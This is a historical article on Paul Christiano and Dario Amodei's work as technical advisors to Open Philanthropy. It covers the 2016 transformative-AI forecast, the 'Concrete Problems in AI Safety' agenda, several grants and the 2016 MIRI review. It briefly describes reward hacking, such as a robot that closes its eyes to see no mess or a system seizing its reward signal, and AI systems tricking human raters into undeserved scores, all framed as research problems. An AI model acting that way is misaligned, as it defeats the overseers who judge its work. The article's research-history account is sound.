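# Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, 2016–2018

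## Who the advisors were and what the role was

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano are machine learning researchers who served as technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker, as it became the main philanthropic funder of AI safety research. They reviewed research for a staff with little machine learning expertise and helped it understand where the field was heading, but they did not formally decide grants. Both also took jobs at OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, and were working there in March 2017 when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to the laboratory.

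Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In September 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI risk, still described it as a joint initiative of Good Ventures and GiveWell when announcing a grant from it (MIRI 2016). The organisation was then called the Open Philanthropy Project, and it has been called Coefficient Giving since 2025.

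Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy as executive director. In his 2016 essay *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that the organisation had deliberately built its process so that key individuals, including him, "carry major weight" in choosing causes and grants. Whom he trusted on a technical subject therefore mattered a good deal.

Daniel Dewey was Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Open Philanthropy first contracted with him in 2015 to map the field. In a talk on the programme, Dewey (2017) described AI risk as an area that took up a lot of senior staff time.

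### Why the staff looked outside

Karnofsky's own history with the subject explains much of it. He wrote in the 2016 essay that for years he had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's warnings about advanced AI, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with relevant credentials did, and he took this to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. But after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet people who worked on AI professionally. They told him that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the topic or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

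By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This was awkward because funders usually find the recognised experts and ask them. If there are none, a funder has to pick its own judges without being well placed to check their work.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 blog post arguing for the cause, Karnofsky made technical expertise one of the programme's principles. He thought researchers were the right people to judge which technical problems looked tractable and which scientists had impressive accomplishments. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have co-funded a 2015 grant competition if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose the winners. But leading researchers were extremely busy, and it was hard to get thorough input from them.

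Karnofsky already knew the people who would give him many hours. In a May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy on how soon advanced AI might arrive, he described the three advisors he had talked to most on that question (Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He added that they were "relatively junior" and not a representative sample, and that leaning on them too heavily carried risks. He defended relying on them by saying that theirs were the only discussions of that depth he could take part in or listen to. In the companion post on the case for the cause, he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

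### The four advisors

Amodei came to AI from biology. He wrote his doctoral dissertation in neuroscience, won the Hertz Foundation's 2012 thesis prize for it, and then studied proteins as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. He was an early supporter of GiveWell and wrote a guest post for its blog in 2009. By 2015 he was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, and by May 2016 he had moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. While there, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accident risks in machine learning systems, in June. He had recently moved to OpenAI when Conn (2016) introduced him on a Future of Life Institute podcast at the end of August. He is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

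Christiano was a theoretical computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He was still a doctoral student there in May 2015, and MIRI still listed him there in its September 2016 list of the advisors. He had thought about the long-term safety problem for longer than the other advisors and had done mathematical work with MIRI. He had also set out his own approach in a series of blog posts, which Karnofsky cited in 2016 as one source of research problems. By March 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him to its board in 2026, he led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He also contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

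The other two advisors, Olah and Steinhardt, had similar backgrounds. Olah worked at Google Brain and had co-written a popular piece on visualising what happens inside a neural network. Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford with nine papers at prominent computer science conferences. All four advisors wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.

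Neither Amodei nor Christiano worked for OpenAI when the paper came out. Amodei worked there when Open Philanthropy announced its MIRI grant a few months later, and both did by the time of the OpenAI grant.

### How the title came about

The advisory role began in the life sciences. After GiveWell moved to San Francisco, Karnofsky began looking into funding biomedical research, a field in which he had no training. In a post for Open Philanthropy, he called Amodei "our informal scientific advisor" for the early stages. Amodei recommended readings and made introductions. Karnofsky mentioned in the same post that the two shared a house. The first firmly dated use of a title is in GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Bruce Alberts on January 29, 2014*, notes of a meeting with a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, which list Amodei as "Scientific Advisor, GiveWell".

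By then he was already doing something similar for AI. On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, to argue about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Karnofsky opened by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy was, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. He asked whether MIRI meant to build a safe AI itself or to produce research that others could use, whether its technical problems would turn out to be useful either way, and whether it was attracting the right people.

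His companions raised the technical objections. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and he was not convinced that engineers had to build safety in from the ground up. Amodei pressed the same point with the example of a Google vision system built by statistical learning, where nobody can say exactly how it classifies what it sees. He was sceptical that this would make an AI containing the system dangerous, because an AI of that ability could probably understand the module and its limits. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He was "basically happy" to use a well-understood learning algorithm that only gathers knowledge about the world, but he worried about components that choose actions, and most of all about those that change the system's own code.

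The meeting looks a lot like the later advisory work, in which a possible grantee made its case and researchers whom Karnofsky trusted tested it. MIRI (2014) introduced everyone in its summary by their posts, with Steinhardt as a graduate student and Amodei as a postdoc in biophysics, and described Karnofsky's side as members of the effective altruism community. The phrase "two science advisors" comes from a later account of the meeting in Open Philanthropy's 2015 report on the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with Karnofsky's blog post. The label is probably fair for Amodei, since GiveWell was using a similar one three months after the meeting. There is less evidence that it fit Steinhardt in 2013.

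The 2015 report also shows what advising meant in practice. Open Philanthropy relied on a conversation with Amodei to judge the credentials of the signatories of an open letter on AI. Another conversation with him was the basis for a paragraph about government surveillance, and he reviewed the section and approved the wording. The report also credits him by name with suggesting that one of the most serious and least studied risks was that advanced AI might upset the balance of power between states.

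"Science advisor" and "scientific advisor" both occur in that report. In August 2015, the heading of Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) gave Steinhardt's title as "Science Advisor". GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, an account of the funder's part in that year's grant competition, describes Amodei as "one of our technical advisors". From 2016 on, "technical advisor" was the usual term. Nothing suggests that the duties changed with the title.

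### When Christiano became an advisor

Christiano's start is harder to date. A commenter on an online forum has claimed that he was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy "in some capacity" since 2012. He was certainly in contact with GiveWell that early. The notes of its *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research*, a discussion of how science works as an institution, list him among nine participants, along with Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky. But they list everyone under an ordinary affiliation, and nobody as an advisor. In August 2013 he joined a recorded phone call with Karnofsky and three others about how to compare causes, which the blogger jefftk (2013) transcribed in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. Two months later, at the MIRI meeting, Karnofsky had to ask Muehlhauser what Christiano was doing for the institute.

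Then, in May 2015, Open Philanthropy interviewed him as an outside expert for its investigation of AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarises his views in three points:

- Faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but other considerations offset this, such as the chance that AI would help with other existential risks. He was highly uncertain about the net effect.
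- If a funder worried about safety began to pay for AI work, even work that might speed up very advanced AI, its entry would probably reduce the risks, because it might push the field towards safety.
- He favoured improvements to the field as a whole, such as bringing in more talented researchers.

The second point is similar to Open Philanthropy's reason for funding OpenAI two years later, although Open Philanthropy did not cite the interview when it explained the grant.

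The heading of the interview describes Christiano only as a doctoral student, while Steinhardt's interview, published three months later in the same series, gives Steinhardt's title as an advisor. Christiano's title could have been left out by oversight, but he was probably not yet an advisor. In a June 2016 post on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the paper's authors were "friends and technical advisors", and MIRI's September list confirms that Christiano was one of the four. He most likely took on the role between May 2015 and June 2016. The commenter's date of 2012 fits the acquaintance, but it fits the role only in a very loose sense of "advisor".

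### What an advisor was not

The advisors' role is clearest in Open Philanthropy's account of its 2016 grant to MIRI, because so many kinds of people took part. Nick Beckstead, a program officer, was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it. Dewey gave him much help. Open Philanthropy explained that "we" in its account referred mainly to the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, a group that did not include the four technical advisors.

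The advisors were also distinct from the external reviewers, eight academics whom Open Philanthropy commissioned to assess particular papers and whose names it kept private. The advisors reviewed papers too, but they also discussed with the staff whether the research mattered at all. They had opinions on funding as well, though Open Philanthropy distinguished them from the people who decided on grants. It reported a general consensus among "our technical advisors and grant decision-makers" that MIRI should get some support.

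The distinction between investigator and advisor matters for conflicts of interest. Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, a later document, grant investigators must disclose relevant relationships internally, and decision-makers consider these before approving anything. Open Philanthropy also has each investigator keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. These duties apply to investigators, and neither Amodei nor Christiano was one.

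When Open Philanthropy (2017) made its grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board, which gave him formal authority over the organisation. Amodei and Christiano were employees of OpenAI and advisors to Open Philanthropy, but neither position gave them a vote on the board.

An advisor could also give money on his own account. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* recorded a $525,000 grant to Ought, a new research organisation, with Dewey as investigator. Christiano, still described as a "technical advisor", had made his own separate grant to Ought.

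### Pay and dates

No known record gives a contract, fee, start date or end date for either man. Open Philanthropy did record some arrangements with other people. Karnofsky wrote that it had contracted with Dewey in 2015, and it made the MIRI grant partly to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. There is nothing in the account of that grant about whether the advisors were also compensated for their time. The word "informal" and the friendships suggest that they were volunteers, but they may have been paid consultants.

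The years 2016 to 2018 are when Open Philanthropy wrote most fully about what its advisors did, not a term of office. Amodei had an advisor's title by January 2014 and still had one in March 2017, while Christiano had one by June 2016 and still had it in May 2018.

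## Setting priorities in 2016: the forecast and the research problems

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI risk a major priority for the year. It was committing mainly senior staff time, which it considered scarcer than money, and planned to review the choice after about a year. The advisors helped with two questions behind the decision: how soon very powerful AI might arrive, and what technical research could make it safer.

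Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, took up the question of timing. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a more detailed definition, he let a system qualify in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
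- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at a similar cost.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and considered this figure moderately robust. He was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put it at 1% or more.

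Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority. The forecast also weakened an objection that had held him back, that future AI would differ so much from today's that technical work done now would be useless. Open Philanthropy explained in its case for the cause that this objection is much less convincing if transformative AI might be only 20 years away.

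### From the advisors' list to the 10% forecast

Karnofsky started with evidence that outsiders could check. In the survey he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, and that people who take part in such surveys might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. Estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power didn't help much either, because they are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

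Karnofsky gave much more weight to long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy had already interviewed the three together in March 2015 for an investigation of machine learning (Open Philanthropy 2015). In his 2016 Open Philanthropy essay on his changes of mind, Karnofsky recalled that he had "significantly" revised his view of AI timing during 2015. He did not say there how much of that was due to the advisors.

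The argument that came out of these discussions begins with the question of how AI progresses. Many people assumed that each human skill would need its own specialised insight, which would make progress slow. Others thought a few general methods might work for almost everything. Karnofsky thought brain science and AI research were compatible with either view.

Recent results gave some support to the second. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced fast progress on several unrelated tasks. On a standard image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Another system learned to play many Atari games without being adjusted for each one. Dewey compiled these examples based on the advisors' sense of what had impressed academic researchers, and left out self-driving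 cars and IBM's quiz-show computer. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI.

To test that idea, the three advisors spent several months drafting a document on the "core open problems" in AI. These were kinds of reasoning that seem important and people can do, but that researchers had not reproduced. The advisors also discussed research that might lead to solutions. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting at its offices with the advisors and three other early-career researchers from universities and industry, and all six later refined the document.

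Karnofsky concluded from their work that the number of core problems was not clearly large, though the group might have missed many. He thought some problems might share a solution, and extensions of deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error, whereas he could name several hard steps in growing meat from stem cells that would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval. The combined subjective odds of the people working on the document came to 10% or more within 20 years.

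That is the same as his own forecast. Karnofsky acknowledged that he could have settled on a "much lower probability" if the list had been longer and more diverse, or if the advisors had given different odds. He called the surveys and hardware trends secondary. He also deferred to the advisors on substance. When he suggested abilities that seemed especially hard to reproduce, such as creativity, he generally found that their thinking was far ahead of his.

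Christiano is not among the advisors Karnofsky named as his main sources on timing. He fits the description of the three researchers who joined at the meeting, but so do many other people. There is therefore good evidence that Amodei influenced the forecast, but none that Christiano did.

### The echo chamber problem

Karnofsky acknowledged that relying on close friends risked creating an "echo chamber", in which they and the effective altruism community might overly reinforce Open Philanthropy's views on the cause. The main safeguard was to talk to other AI researchers. By the time of the second May post, Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with researchers it did not already know well, and had held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff made a particular effort to find sceptics, but met fewer strong ones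 than they expected and came away slightly more positive about the cause.

Open Philanthropy's conversations with researchers gave limited reassurance about its plans. A few prominent researchers whom it suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not spent much time on AI risk. They could say whether the plans sounded reasonable, but a short conversation gave them little chance to work out whether the advisors had overlooked a major obstacle. Karnofsky described these talks as covering his "high-level conclusions", and he did not say that anyone outside the group of six had examined the list of problems.

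Readers could not examine the list because it was unpublished, and Karnofsky left it to the six to decide whether to release it. The conversations with outsiders were confidential, so Open Philanthropy reported only their gist. Karnofsky admitted that even the full list would not be enough for readers to reach his conclusions, which also rested on his trust in the advisors. He had to believe that they were among the stronger researchers in their fields, would hear of important insights elsewhere, and reported accurately what their colleagues thought. He saw no way for outsiders to reach the same view except by becoming experts or building "high-trust relationships" with advisors of their own.

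Selection bias is also a problem, one Karnofsky had noticed in the surveys but did not raise about the six. Someone willing to spend months on a speculative document about the path to transformative AI probably already thinks the path might be short. Karnofsky would have preferred a larger and more varied panel of leading researchers who revised their forecasts over several rounds, but he thought this might take years to arrange, if it was possible at all. He also conceded that if Open Philanthropy had existed in earlier decades, it might well have believed the overconfident AI forecasts of the time.

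In his favour, he needed only a one-in-ten chance, and the survey evidence, though flawed, supported the forecast independently of his friends' views. The 25 conversations were probably enough to show that researchers did not find the forecast absurd, but they were a much weaker check on whether the six shared a mistake about how hard the remaining problems were.

### The research agenda

Alongside the work on timing, Open Philanthropy asked several technical advisors which technical safety problems were most important, and it hoped eventually to offer substantial funding for work on them. Its May case for the cause already contained a provisional list, which included systems that seize control of their own reward signal and systems whose actions have unreasonably far-reaching effects. The last item was a set of challenges connected to the approach in Christiano's blog posts, the only individual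 researcher's programme that the list named.

A month later, Amodei, the other three advisors and their two co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They concentrated on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They described five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way, because its objective gives no weight to anything else in the room.
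- **Reward hacking:** a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may simply close its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot inspect every action closely, so a system has to learn what they want from a few careful evaluations and many cheaper signals.
- **Safe exploration:** a robot that learns by trying things out should experiment with mopping strategies, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
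- **Distributional shift:** a system should recognise when its surroundings differ from those it was trained in, and should not assume that what it learned there still applies.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which its authors thought led to imprecise speculation. It proposed small experiments that a machine learning laboratory could run immediately. In one, a system would learn a simple control task while seeing its reward in only a random 10% of attempts.

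That experiment is in the section on oversight, where Christiano's influence is easiest to see. A footnote there credits much of the discussion to an informal essay by one of the authors, most likely Christiano, who was publishing a series of essays called "AI Control" at the time. One method in the section is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano later worked on at OpenAI, uses much the same idea.

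Open Philanthropy endorsed the agenda within days. In his June post on the paper by Amodei and colleagues, Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy "would be most excited to fund". Two days later, the organisation added a link to the paper in its May case for the cause.

The funder asked its advisors which problems mattered, then publicly endorsed a list they had written. Karnofsky disclosed the connection in the June post. But researchers tend to think well of the problems they work on, and a major funder's endorsement gives others a reason to choose the same ones. The authors partly guarded against this by reviewing a large body of earlier work by other people, especially on safe exploration and distributional shift.

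### Grants with a documented advisory role

An endorsement does not mean a grant was made, so the advisors' influence is better judged by whether they affected particular funding decisions. Open Philanthropy described their part in several technical grants.

The fullest description is of the review of a proposal by Percy Liang, a computer science professor at Stanford. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, two technical advisors reviewed the proposal and recommended to Dewey, the grant investigator, that the organisation fund it. They disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years in May 2017 and left the research plan open so that the discussion could continue. It said it would base any renewal partly on its advisors' evaluation of his work. It did not name the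 two advisors, so there is no way to tell whether they included Amodei or Christiano, or whether Steinhardt, who had been a doctoral student at Stanford the year before, reviewed a proposal from his own university.

The advisors were more critical of a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a leading deep learning laboratory. They praised his abilities and reputation, but some had reservations about his research plan. Open Philanthropy (2017) still recommended $2.4 million for the institute in July, saying it was "not especially concerned" because disagreement was normal in such a new field. It expected the grant to be worthwhile even if Bengio pursued exactly the projects he had proposed. The advisors' praise also counted in his favour, as they had helped to persuade the staff that many of the most talented researchers passed through his laboratory,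 which made it a good place to recruit people to AI safety. The advisors' assessment would again be a factor in deciding whether to renew the grant.

Neither account names an advisor, but Open Philanthropy named Christiano when it explained its 2018 grant to Ought, which is the clearest case of individual influence. It gave four reasons for supporting the new organisation, including that Christiano was excited by its plan and work, "and we trust his judgement", and that research on "deliberation and amplification" was important and neglected. This is work on combining people and machine learning systems so that the whole stays in line with human interests. Open Philanthropy referred readers to a post by Christiano for an explanation of it.

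Christiano had therefore explained the idea, vouched for Ought and given it money himself. His endorsement might have counted for less if Open Philanthropy's staff had been able to judge the research themselves. Open Philanthropy also cited evidence such as Ought's link to a Stanford professor and its place in a start-up programme, but called these signs "minor". It planned for Dewey and "another technical advisor", probably someone other than Christiano, to check on Ought's progress. It later recommended a further $1,000,000 for Ought in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020.

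Christiano was himself a small funder by then. In August 2017, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) offered about $120,000 for independent researchers. He said the money had no connection with any organisation that happened to "employ me as a researcher or advisor". He did not name Open Philanthropy, but the word "employ" is a slight hint that his advisory work was paid.

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 for a new AI safety centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical advisor would consider its reputation reasonably good. Open Philanthropy did not say whether any advisor had helped decide on the grant.

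Other grants only resemble the agenda. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes $1,450,016 in gifts for two professors to study how badly specified objectives lead robots to misbehave, a topic close to the first two problems in the 2016 paper. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* reports about $1,245,000 for seven doctoral students chosen from more than 180 applicants. Dewey investigated both, and neither account mentions an advisor. Open Philanthropy may have consulted the advisors, or Dewey may simply have agreed with them about what was worth funding.

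### The forecast and the advisors since 2016

Open Philanthropy kept to the forecast and fixed its end date. In his 2017 talk, Dewey stated it as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, so that the 20-year period would not restart every year. Open Philanthropy later added that the full impact did not have to arrive by then, as long as developments in AI had more or less "locked in" a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This makes the forecast harder to score, because people can disagree for a long time about whether a change is locked in.

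In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organisation's leaders, wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the forecast had felt "very bold" in 2016, but that some of their early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for artificial general intelligence at June 2033.

In December 2026, no AI system meets Karnofsky's detailed definition. AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but people still supervise it, and people still do most jobs. The bet on deep learning has succeeded. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that researchers had found it hard to combine deep learning with symbolic and logical reasoning. Systems built on deep learning now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write most of the leading laboratories' code. The advisors were right that general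 methods could achieve a great deal. This does not show that their list of core problems was good, since they could have reached a sound forecast from an incomplete list.

Open Philanthropy also continued to consult technical advisors. For a 2025 call for proposals on technical safety research, with a budget of roughly $40 million over five months, it drew up 21 research areas "in consultation with our technical advisors", whom it did not name. Several of the areas come from the problems of 2016, including one on AI systems that trick their human raters into giving them undeserved scores. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* warns that the choice of areas was biased towards those its grant evaluators already knew.

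## Judging proposals and papers: the 2015 grant competition and MIRI

A year before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, an advisor helped it choose research projects. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute opened a competition for about $6 million of it, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy followed the proposals closely, intending to add money if good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

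### Amodei on the review panel

Howie Lempel, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help. According to GiveWell, the review showed that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. As a likely funder, Open Philanthropy could comment on which proposals should go through to the second round.

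Amodei joined the competition's review panel too. He argued for 11 proposals to advance, and 10 did. Of those 10, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The competition supported 37 projects in total.

Open Philanthropy assessed the results a year and a half into the projects. Dewey and Lempel thought Amodei's presence on the panel had probably been a net benefit. They had the impression, but weren't certain, that the 10 proposals would not have advanced without him. They considered it a good sign that four of these later won funding, and they remembered his contributions to the panel's meetings as valuable.

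This is weak evidence that he improved the outcome. A grant shows that a panel liked a proposal, not how the research turned out. Open Philanthropy admitted having no confident view of what the four projects were likely to achieve. It did read the first-year reports of about eight projects that would have missed the cut-off without its money, and found that six had gone fairly well, but it did not say whether any of Amodei's four were among them. Four successes out of ten also mean little without the success rate of the other finalists. The people judging his effect were hardly outsiders, since Lempel had worked with him on the competition and Dewey had helped the institute run it before joining Open Philanthropy. Amodei probably did change which projects got money, but it is unknown whether the money was better spent as a result.

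GiveWell also published a list of ties between the funder's staff and the applicants. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and "a paid scientific advisor to the Open Philanthropy Project", so Open Philanthropy was paying at least one advisor by August 2015. GiveWell did not name the applicant. It could have been Christiano, who won funding for a project on how AI systems might learn what people value, or Steinhardt, whose 2016 workshop the competition supported. GiveWell did not say whether Amodei helped judge his fellow advisor's application.

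### How the MIRI review worked

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to judge a single organisation, MIRI, whose work few outsiders understood. Its main research programme, Agent Foundations, uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning system should work. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013, but this time the advisors had to assess its proofs.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. By Open Philanthropy's account, two of the four advisors reviewed each of the first four results in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours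 trying to understand the research agenda, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors then spent a whole day comparing their impressions.

The external reviewers and the advisors answered different questions. Beckstead explained the plan in an email, which MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. External reviewers would judge the reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the theory of reasoning. Beckstead specifically excluded the results' value for reducing AI risk, which the advisors would judge along with how much progress the results made by MIRI's own standards.

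### What the papers were about

One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same for its successor, so the program must rely on proofs produced by a system much like itself. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar used a tower of systems in which each can prove that a slightly weaker one below it is reliable. A stronger starting assumption allows a taller tower. They implemented this in proof-checking software.

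The other four results were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out. For example, a sensible person would give a one in ten chance that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. Under standard probability theory, however, the probability has to be 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already fixes the digit.

*Inductive Coherence* gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should not add to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was about learning from patterns in earlier answers when each answer may take longer to arrive than the last. It showed that no method can always keep up with the best predictor in a pool, but that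 a method can eventually match it if some predictor in the pool makes the best possible forecasts. Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft proposed a way to define good approximate answers. The fifth result, logical induction, came from attempts to combine the advantages of the first two methods.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which omitted Kosoy's draft and the fifth result. Three of the four advisors allowed Open Philanthropy to include anonymised versions of their reviews.

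Fallenstein and Kumar did best. Their external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that the pair had not yet tried the method on any real self-updating program. One advisor thought their work looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research" because future AI systems probably wouldn't reason by proving theorems.

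*Inductive Coherence* was less well received. An external reviewer pointed out that its guarantees hold only in the long run, and suspected that nobody could tell how far an early estimate was from its final value. An advisor objected that this was a safety problem, because a system could meet the paper's definition while being certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time.

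The paper on delays did worst. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the main proof that looked repairable with considerable effort.

The advisors' published reviews rated value for AI safety from "fairly typical" to "less promising than usual". The more favourable rating was for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, and the advisor who gave it thought the paper was about as promising as the proposals in the Future of Life Institute's competition.

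### The verdict and the money

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. It considered the second conclusion particularly tentative. With the advisors' help, it likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get considerably more done in that time.

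The advisors also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Their views on timing had already shaped Open Philanthropy's forecast, so the same few people influenced both how urgent the cause seemed and which research suited it. The forecast put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which still left a large chance of other outcomes in which MIRI's approach might matter more.

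Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but recommended $500,000 for one year. It thought it could justify any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose one that would signal its attitude accurately. MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and a grant might bring more people and more varied ideas into the field.

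Another reason was that Open Philanthropy doubted its own verdict. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand better than the others how the work could help, because he had longer experience of the subject. His view was not enough to secure the larger grant. This is one of the few cases where Open Philanthropy described how a named advisor differed from the rest.

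### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that external reviewers would call each paper "good", "bad" or "meh", or not know what to make of it. The table leaves out "meh", which he thought was the most likely response to every paper except Kosoy's.

| Paper | "Good" | "Bad" | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 25% | Impressive work that few people could do |
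| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 20% | Reasonable mathematics of doubtful significance |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 35% | A minor result with gaps in its proof |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares was too pessimistic about the first paper. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After one reviewer criticised the proof in the paper on delays, he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. Otherwise the reviews were much as he expected, and he agreed with nearly everything in the one that mentioned a day or two of a student's time. He had told Beckstead in advance that the paper was exciting mostly when combined with *Inductive Coherence*, and that he counted the two as a single result.

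MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to talk to its researchers. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the work. But MIRI could hardly expect a funder to pay for progress that qualified readers could not see. Open Philanthropy answered that it knew of no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers.

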